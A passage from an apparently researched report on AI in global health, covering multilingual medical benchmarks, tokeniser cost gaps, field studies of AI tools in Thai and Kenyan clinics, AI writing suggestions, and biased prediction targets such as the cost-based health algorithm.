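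The test probably overstates how much location helps, because its makers matched diseases to places where they are common. It also includes 52 diseases in equal numbers, although some are more common than others among real patients. A model that is good at recognising rare tropical diseases could still be bad at telling the common causes of fever apart.

Clinicians can also write the questions where they practise, which is how Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) built the medical benchmark *AfriMed-QA*. According to *KGARevion* (2024), a paper on a medical AI system tested on *AfriMed-QA*, the benchmark has 15,275 questions across 32 specialties, from more than 500 contributors in 16 African countries. *KGARevion* adds that the health systems behind the questions don't have their data online, so language models could not already have known the questions and answers.

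That argument was good for the exact questions in 2024, though a model could know many of the underlying facts from textbooks. It is weaker now because the benchmark is public and newer models may have trained on it. A single African score averages over 16 countries with different guidelines and disease rates. Kenyans who would dismiss a Nigerian answer about nutrition might also object to parts of a pan-African exam.

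### Should the answer change with the language?

MATRI's builders expected a patient profile to get the same severity level in all three languages. That is surely right for emergencies. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) examines whether it is right in general. The researchers surveyed people in several professions and countries, telling them that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages. They asked whether the answer should rest on current science whatever the language, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture that goes with the language. They also asked language models the same question.

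The two options match the two sides of a debate in the literature, and the paper acknowledges that whether either position suits every question is a separate matter. Both options also leave out the patient's location, which is what matters in the malaria example. A model that infers the country from the language will give the wrong answer to a Chichewa speaker in London, who needs one based on London's disease rates, and to an English speaker in Lilongwe, who needs one based on Malawi's.

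Developers still need a way to tell a legitimate difference from a mistake. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) offers one for systems that answer from documents. A language model answers a question from a document in one language and then from documents in another. It then labels each pair of answers as consistent, contradictory or culturally different, unless there is too little information to decide. The question stays in one language throughout, so mistranslating it can't cause the difference. A health ministry could use this method to find contradictions between its English and Chichewa leaflets, but someone should check the answers labelled "culturally different", because a dangerous error could easily be mislabelled that way.

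### Why some languages cost more

Language also affects the price of an answer, because companies charge for their models by the token. Tokens are the units into which a tokeniser splits text before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of text. A common method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often until the vocabulary is full. The word "hospital" is so common in English that it can become a single token. A word in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, is much rarer in the sample and may be split into several tokens. Since each Amharic character takes up three bytes, even one character may need several tokens.

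Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser, the text took 1.42 times as many tokens in Swahili as in English, 3.14 times as many in Yoruba, and 6.76 times as many in Amharic.

The table applies these ratios to a sentence that takes 20 tokens in English, at an imaginary price of $5 per million tokens.

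| Language | Tokens in the sentence | Cost of a million such messages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | $100 |
| Swahili | 28 | $142 |
| Yoruba | 63 | $314 |
| Amharic | 135 | $676 |

A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. A service like MATRI, which gives its model passages from medical guidelines, could fit in only about 15 percent as much guidance in Amharic as in English.

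Câmara founded a company that is developing its own tokeniser, so he has an interest in showing that existing ones are bad, but anyone can repeat the counts. The ratios depend on the text. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) used programming lessons and found a lower ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba on the same tokeniser. This was still the highest ratio for that tokeniser in their study, although Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet. They suggest that its accent marks and its rarity in the training text may both contribute.

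They also found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokeniser but about 4.5 times as many on the tokenisers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models that anyone can download. A clinic that avoids fees by running a free model on its own computer may therefore need more memory and time to process Bengali.

Tokenisers are one of the clearest examples of how the origin of data shapes an AI system. Câmara found that Chinese takes 0.84 times as many tokens as English on the tokeniser of the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared with 1.13 times on OpenAI's. Portuguese takes only 0.64 times as many tokens as English on the tokeniser of Tucano, a Brazilian model. A language's ratio to English can also fall quickly. Between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 tokenisers, it fell from 5.41 to 1.53 for Hindi, but only from 9.99 to 6.76 for Amharic.

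Newer tokenisers still use fewer tokens for English than for most other languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) compared English with 124 other languages and found that the median language takes 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens, depending on the tokeniser. It also warns against comparing companies' prices per token, because tokenisers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude 5 models split the English test text into 84,000 tokens, while the others in the comparison split it into 52,000 to 54,000.

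Developers may be able to reduce the penalty without training a new model. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added tokens to the existing vocabulary of a small Llama model so that characters previously split into several tokens needed only one each. They tested 12 low-resource languages. The model's internal state at the end of a text was often similar for the original and shortened inputs, which suggests that little meaning was lost.

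### The case that the gap is closing

Models do not always give worse answers in languages that cost more to use. GPT-5.4 scored 89.1 percent on Global MMLU in Amharic, higher than in Yoruba (83.8 percent) and only about four points lower than in English.

That figure comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of the model and also includes other companies' models. The table gives some of the card's Global MMLU scores, in percent. The second row is an average over 15 languages with plenty of text, such as French, Chinese and Arabic.

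| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| High-resource average | 89.2 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Swahili | 83.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Chichewa | 72.0 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| Yoruba | 76.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 88.4 |
| Igbo | 71.9 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 89.3 |

Sonnet 4.6, the weakest of these models, scores 19.8 points lower in Chichewa than in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only 5.1 points lower. Gemini's score in Chichewa equals Sonnet's average in high-resource languages such as French and Chinese, so on this test, switching from Sonnet to Gemini would make up for a Malawian user's disadvantage in writing in Chichewa.

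The true gaps may be even smaller. Singh and colleagues had only machine translations for 16 of the 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. In other languages, reviewers edited 37 percent of the machine translations they checked. Mistranslation may therefore have caused some of the errors in Igbo and Chichewa. It is a less likely explanation for Gemini's score in Yoruba, which is 5.9 points below its score in English, because professional translators produced the Yoruba version.

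Newer models score higher still. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0 percent over all 42 languages, which is higher than Opus 4.8's score in English alone.

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (2026), Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for the trend across 20 models. They argue that the usual measure, the difference between a model's scores in two languages, is misleading. A tiny model that gets almost everything wrong in English can't score much lower in Swahili, so its gap is small. On one test, the gap was 2.7 points for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 6.4 points for the largest, although the largest carried over more of what it could do in English.

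They therefore asked a model every question ten times in the original language and ten times in each of the others, and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a straight line, starting at zero, through these pairs of success rates and used its slope as the score. A slope of 1 means the model loses no accuracy when the language changes. A slope of 0.75 means that if the model always gets a question right in English, it gets it right about three times in four in another language. In the Gemma example the slope rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

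On a test of general knowledge and reasoning in 28 languages other than English, the median slope rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for newer ones. On a school mathematics test, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Bajpai and colleagues call both tests nearly solved as measures of this gap. They acknowledge that newer models may have trained on the test questions, which would exaggerate the progress.

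Size alone seems to matter less than one might expect. On a factual test, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B answered 25.4 percent of questions correctly in the other languages, compared with 18.0 percent for the 20B version. But both had a slope of about 0.82, so the larger model scored higher mainly because it had learned more facts to begin with. Bajpai and colleagues think how developers pretrain a model probably matters more than its size.

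### Where a gap remains

That factual test is the exception to the trend. It uses facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and models must answer questions about them in eleven other languages without searching the web. Newer models showed no clear improvement in carrying facts from one language to another. The average slope was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between those that don't, while on the other two tests the script made almost no difference. Reasoning apparently transfers between languages much better than facts do. Bajpai and colleagues consider this a minor problem because a model can usually search for a fact, but search helps only if somebody has put the fact online and the search finds it in the other language.

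Multiple-choice questions are also easier than much of what people want from a model. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages and back again, and scored the results. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on low-resource languages, Qwen3.5, scored 64.4. GPT-OSS 120B scored 79.0 on high-resource languages and 27.8 on low-resource ones.

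Longer tasks can magnify a small disadvantage. If a model completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 99 percent of the time in English and 98 percent in another language, it finishes the whole task without an error 90 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in the other. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 82.7 percent of the English tasks and 73.6 percent of those in the other languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was 8.8 points. Opus 4.7's average gap on Global MMLU was smaller, at 3.6 points, though the two tests cover different languages. Poor translations explain some of the agents' failures, but a gap of about nine points is large enough to matter to someone who relies on an agent for work.

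The largest gap is in the translated part of *Global PIQA*, which has simple questions about everyday objects that have little to do with local customs. The best proprietary model tested scored 68 points higher in its best language than in its worst. It therefore scored at most 32 percent in its worst language, where guessing would get 25 percent because each question has four options. The best open model scored over 25 percent lower on average in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa than in those of Europe or East Asia. These results are from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gaps.

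Tests based on local knowledge show a less serious problem where the languages are better documented. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 reports scores of 90.5 percent on INCLUDE and 93.2 percent on Global MMLU. The two tests have different questions, so the 2.7-point difference doesn't measure a lack of local knowledge. The INCLUDE score does suggest that the model knows much of what schools and licensing boards in many countries require. Exam material may be easier for a model to learn than other parts of a culture, because people write textbooks for it. *Global PIQA* is meant to test knowledge that everybody in a community has but nobody has bothered to write down.

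Averages can also hide a low score in one language. The card for Fable 5.1 gives no scores for individual languages, and scoring 10 points lower in one language would reduce an average over 42 languages by only 0.24 points. Most languages are not in these averages. Assamese, the language in which MATRI missed the most emergencies, is in neither Global MMLU nor MILU, an Indian benchmark that Anthropic also reports, so a model could get much better or worse at Assamese without changing either score.

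## Studies of AI in use in clinics and in writing

Even a benchmark that covered every language would miss problems that arise where people use AI, such as badly lit examination rooms and patients who can't take another day off work. Field studies, in which researchers watch or measure people using a system at work, can detect these problems, but they are slow and expensive. Two of the most informative in medicine come from Thailand and Kenya.

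### An eye test in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Google had built a deep-learning system that detected the retinal damage with more than 90 percent accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

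Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. It rejected more than a fifth of the eye photos. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily leave work. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part in the study, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Nurses also spent time retaking or editing photos, and were frustrated when the system rejected photos they thought showed a healthy eye. They may not always have been right, since Beede and colleagues found that nurses' skill at reading the photos varied. The system also ran on remote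 computers, so patients at clinics with slow internet had to wait.

Rejected photos can lead to many unnecessary referrals. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 need a specialist, and the system rejects a fifth of the photos at random and reads the rest perfectly. It refers 80 people because it found disease and 200 because their photos were bad. Of those 200, 180 don't need a specialist, so nearly two-thirds of the 280 referrals are unnecessary.

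Part of the problem was the data. A system trained on more photos from badly lit rooms might be able to grade more of them. But the referral rule also rested on the assumption that sending a patient to a specialist is an easy precaution, which may be true in a hospital with its own eye department. Another assumption was that clinics have a fast internet connection. Google could correct the first assumption without new data. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, it changed the study's rules so that specialists would review rejected photos before anyone asked the patient to travel.

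A later paper by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports the system's accuracy at primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 91.4 percent of the cases that threatened patients' sight, compared with 84.8 percent for retina specialists, and was about as good as the specialists at recognising patients without such disease. Google helped to pay for the study. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues still warn that large screening programmes in poorer countries must take local conditions and routines into account. The system could evidently detect the disease in Thai patients, and most of the nurses' earlier complaints were about other things.

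### A language model in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one, see most of the patients. In early 2024, Penda added a button to its record-keeping software. Clicking it sent a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned advice. The model's instructions included no Kenyan guidelines.

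*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 1,469 of these consultations by Kenyan doctors. The doctors judged that the advice fully or mostly fit local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but that it included something potentially harmful in 7.8 percent. Some mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the setting. The model took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, though Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are expected. Even a benchmark of African medical exam questions would probably not include a clinic's own shorthand.

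Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care, such as recommending a test the clinics couldn't do. This seems to have been a small part of the danger, since the doctors classed only three of the 115 harmful answers as unsuited to the culture or context. They classed 54 as recommending an inappropriate medicine, though a few of those medicines may have been inappropriate because Kenyan clinics don't stock them.

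Clinicians changed nothing in 62 percent of the consultations. They seemed to follow harmful advice more often than helpful advice (58 percent of the time against 22 percent), but this comparison is less reliable than it appears. Most of the answers rated as major safety concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician left that treatment in the notes, the reviewers could count this as following harmful advice.

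*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, for 2025. Penda changed the model's instructions rather than retraining it, adding a summary of clinical guidelines, its own protocols and information about diseases in Kenya. It also gave the model examples of what deserved a green light (no concerns), a yellow light (advice the clinician may open) or a red light (a warning they must acknowledge before continuing).

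Much of the remaining work concerned the clinics' routines. In early tests, incomplete patient histories kept triggering red alerts. The alerts were medically reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to act on all of them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda had also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version therefore ran whenever they finished a section of the notes.

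Sometimes the clinic had to adapt to the tool instead. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for the tool's warnings to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The tool was also slow when many clinicians used it at once, which had not shown up in testing before the launch. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

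### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Its study with OpenAI compared visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with visits to 49 who didn't. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, though their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

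The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are calculated from the relative reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Part of the visit | Visits with errors, without the tool (%) | Visits with errors, with the tool (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28 | 19 | 32 |
| Tests | 35 | 31 | 10 |
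| Diagnosis | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| Treatment | 57 | 49 | 13 |

In February, while clinicians were still getting used to the tool, errors in diagnosis fell by 6 percent and errors in treatment by 4 percent, and chance could explain both. After that, Penda had respected colleagues coach the others and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had raised several red alerts. The clinician may never have seen them, because the alerts didn't yet appear reliably.

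The graders saw only the notes, and the tool made the notes longer. If a clinician examines a child's throat but doesn't write it down, a grader may think the exam was skipped, so part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping. When two of OpenAI's own models graded the notes, the drop in treatment errors was larger, at 19 to 22 percent. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly. The doctors who graded the notes often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

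Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That gap could be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered. Whether patients seek help elsewhere after a visit can also be a misleading measure of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine did so less often than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9 percent against 12.3 percent), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

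### Did patients recover?

A second trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' health more carefully. From April to July 2025, it enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Six family doctors with at least ten years' experience in Kenya decided which cases counted.

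Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2 percent) in the group with the tool and 94 (2.0 percent) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Adjustment probably reverses the direction because some clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One supplied 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, so readers could easily miss that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

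Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, which was optimistic for a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public that an alert led her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy whom she would otherwise have sent home with a cold. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases are too rare to show up clearly among 9,691 patients.

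The panel did find better notes with the tool. The odds that a recorded diagnosis or treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. This agrees with the earlier study, and here all the graders were Kenyan doctors. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, though patients with a fever were no less likely to get them.

A model built in California can therefore help clinicians in Nairobi, at least to write down better diagnoses and plans. How much the local adaptation contributed is still unknown, because both studies compared the adapted tool with no tool. The review of the first version suggests GPT-4o's advice already fit most Kenyan guidelines before anyone adapted it. Much of the later work went into the timing, speed and number of alerts, problems that different training data wouldn't have fixed. Some medical gaps remained,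 and clinicians asked for better coverage of Kenyan guidelines on topics including meningitis and heart attacks. A trial that gave half the clinicians the tool with Kenyan guidelines and half the same tool without them would show what the guidelines add.

### One network, and few others

All three Kenyan studies come from a single private network that was unusually well prepared. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise its compliance with guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent. The tool might do more good where care is worse, as Agweyu and colleagues suggest, but a clinic without reliable computers couldn't use it.

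Evidence from other poor countries is scarce. *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024) identified 159 studies in which AI influenced patients' care, including 44 in the United States and 43 in China. High-income countries accounted for 74.0 percent, upper-middle-income countries for 23.7 percent, and lower-middle-income countries, which include India and Kenya, for 1.7 percent. Only one study took place in a low-income country, Mozambique. The search covered only English-language journals and ended in January 2024, so it missed work in other languages and everything from Penda.

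More evidence may come from Rwanda. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to record community health workers' conversations with patients in two districts and test whether language models could help. Penda's tool worked from typed notes rather than recorded conversations.

Developers also took part in much of this research. Google employees studied Google's eye test. OpenAI paid for the first comparison at Penda, chose the graders, helped with the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors. The second trial was more independent, with money from the Gates Foundation, though three of its 15 authors worked for Penda. Developers have an obvious interest in good results, but Google's researchers published the nurses' complaints, and the OpenAI study reported that patients were no better off.

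### Writing with an American autocomplete

A computer's suggestions may change what people write, although writers can ignore them even more easily than clinicians can. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited online. Each participant wrote three short essays and an email in English, on the same topics as in the later experiment with the Indian model Sarvam-M. Of the 118 participants, 65 were randomly chosen to get autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

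Indians with suggestions finished 35 percent faster than Indians without them, and Americans 30 percent faster, but the difference was not significant. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians wrote fewer words per second for each suggestion they accepted. This ratio doesn't measure benefit. If two people both write 0.4 words a second, and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, though the suggestions may have sped them up equally. Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions (25 percent against 19 percent), which by itself lowers their score.

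Indians also modified suggestions in slightly more of their pieces (63.5 percent against 59.4 percent), which might mean the suggestions suited them less. The paper reports this gap as statistically significant, but the test counts repeated resamples of the same pieces as independent data. With so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that the writing itself changed is stronger. The average similarity between essays by Indians and Americans on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means the same. To find out which group had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. Indian writing became more like American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, a small shift, and American writing became more like Indian writing by 0.12. A program trained to guess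 the writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, little better than guessing.

Some of this may be a move towards GPT-4o's stock phrases, such as hoping that an email "finds you well", rather than towards American writing in particular. Americans' essays also became more like one another, by about as much as Indians' did. But only the Indians' vocabulary changed. They used less varied words than Americans when writing unaided, and suggestions closed the gap.

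Some essays written with suggestions were also vaguer. An Indian who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another, writing with suggestions, described gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". The model always suggested Christmas first for a festival and pizza or sushi first for a food. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi and none without them did, but the share who chose Christmas hardly differed (five of 36 against three of 24). These numbers are too small to show that the model changed anyone's preferences.

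The Indian participants were not typical of their country. They used an English-language website for paid studies, and 85 percent had a degree. If they already knew American culture well, the experiment may understate how much the suggestions would change other people's writing.

GPT-4o could produce Indian suggestions, and did so once a writer had typed something Indian. Agarwal and colleagues had deliberately told it nothing about who was writing, as many real products would. They recommend that writing tools ask users for samples of their own work. Samples are probably a better guide than nationality, since Sarvam-M, when told that the writer was Indian, suggested Indian foods and festivals in the style of a travel brochure.

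## How a goal is turned into a prediction target

The developers of the eye test in Thailand and the clinical tool in Nairobi decided what their software should look for before any nurse or clinician used it. Data scientists call this stage problem formulation. They turn a broad goal, such as finding the patients who most need help, into a target variable that a computer can learn to predict from existing records. The imagined team in Malawi was doing this when it considered using hospital admission as a proxy for needing help.

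### From a good lead to a score of 500

Few researchers have watched people at work formulating a problem. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. They follow a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. It wanted the dealers to remain customers, so a manager asked the data scientists to improve the quality of the leads.

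Nobody had defined lead quality. Some employees thought it depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. Everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined quality as whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Because dealers had different rules for approving loans, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

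For that, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little reason to. The team turned instead to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. CarCorp had approximate scores for about 10 percent of its leads, and American law barred it from getting exact ones from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. The new task was to predict the scores of the other 90 percent.

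The approximate scores were ranges, and CarCorp's suppliers used different ones. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts pointed out that, according to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. The team then needed only two categories, above 500 and below, and a good lead became a person with a predicted score above 500.

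This version was chosen because it used data that CarCorp already had and made the ranges easier to combine. It still didn't work, because many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which includes both sides of the dividing line, and the best models sorted them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team decided not to buy better data, partly because it couldn't tell beforehand whether the data would be useful, and the project was halted two months later.

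The choice of target would have mattered to borrowers. With matching, someone with a score of 480 might still have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people, whereas the cut-off would have kept her application from every dealer. But Passi and Barocas point out that matching isn't clearly fairer, since it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The team didn't explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

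Passi and Barocas chose this project because its reformulations were easy to see, but they observed similar dynamics in other projects at the company. Later interviews suggest that the pattern is common. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues asked 15 data scientists in education and health care how they had chosen targets in past projects, and gave them a hypothetical project to work through. The data scientists tried out whatever outcomes they had, replaced those that proved too hard to predict, or combined several into one. They rarely started from a definition and collected data to fit it.

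Guerdan and colleagues identify five criteria that the data scientists tried to satisfy: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. Only validity concerns whether the target measures what it is supposed to. The other four are practical, and data scientists would probably care about them as much in Lilongwe as in Pittsburgh.

### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known example of a bad target comes from American hospitals, many of which run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use algorithms to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such algorithms were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

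*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The data included the algorithm's scores, medical records and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider patients who scored lower but still above the 55th percentile.

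Although the algorithm didn't use race, Black patients in effect had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm's target was the cost of each patient's care in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, that care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked the predictions only against costs would have found almost no bias.

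Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even an accurate forecast of cost was an unfair measure of need. Suppose, for illustration, that each chronic illness adds $2,500 a year to a White patient's costs and $2,000 to a Black patient's, and that the programme takes everyone expected to cost at least $10,000. A White patient would qualify with four illnesses, but a Black patient would need five.

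Cost is misleading because it reflects the care that people receive, and access to care in the United States is unequal. Lack of insurance can't explain the difference, since every patient in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport, childcare or time off work, that many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust doctors, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. The Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which fits with getting care late.

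To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, without using race, and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black patients in the group (%) | Share of all patients' costs (%) | Share of all active chronic illnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
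| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Predicting illness instead of cost raised the proportion of Black patients in the group from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The same study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the proportion of Black patients selected automatically, comes from a simulation of removing the bias. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance, the rise to 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

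Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, compared with an expected 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The share would have been 26.9 percent if doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score.

The company that made the algorithm confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

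### Knee pain that the X-ray grade misses

Patients can also supply the target. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Black Americans report more knee pain than White Americans with the same grade. Many researchers inferred that the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress. It could also come from damage in the knee that the scale doesn't capture, and an algorithm trained to reproduce doctors' grades would miss that damage too.

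In 2021, Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, using only the X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 Americans and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295. On the pain questionnaire, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients, nearly all of whom were White. Among patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for about 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's scores accounted for about 43 percent. The network's scores also explained more of the gaps between other groups than the grades did.

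| Gap in pain between | Explained by doctors' grades (%) | Explained by the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9 | 43 |
| Patients with lower and higher incomes | 16 | 32 |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 8 | 30 |

Pierson and colleagues found that the network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to recognise Black patients' knees and predict more pain for them. But it accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 percent for the grades, and the researchers don't know what it detects in the X-rays.

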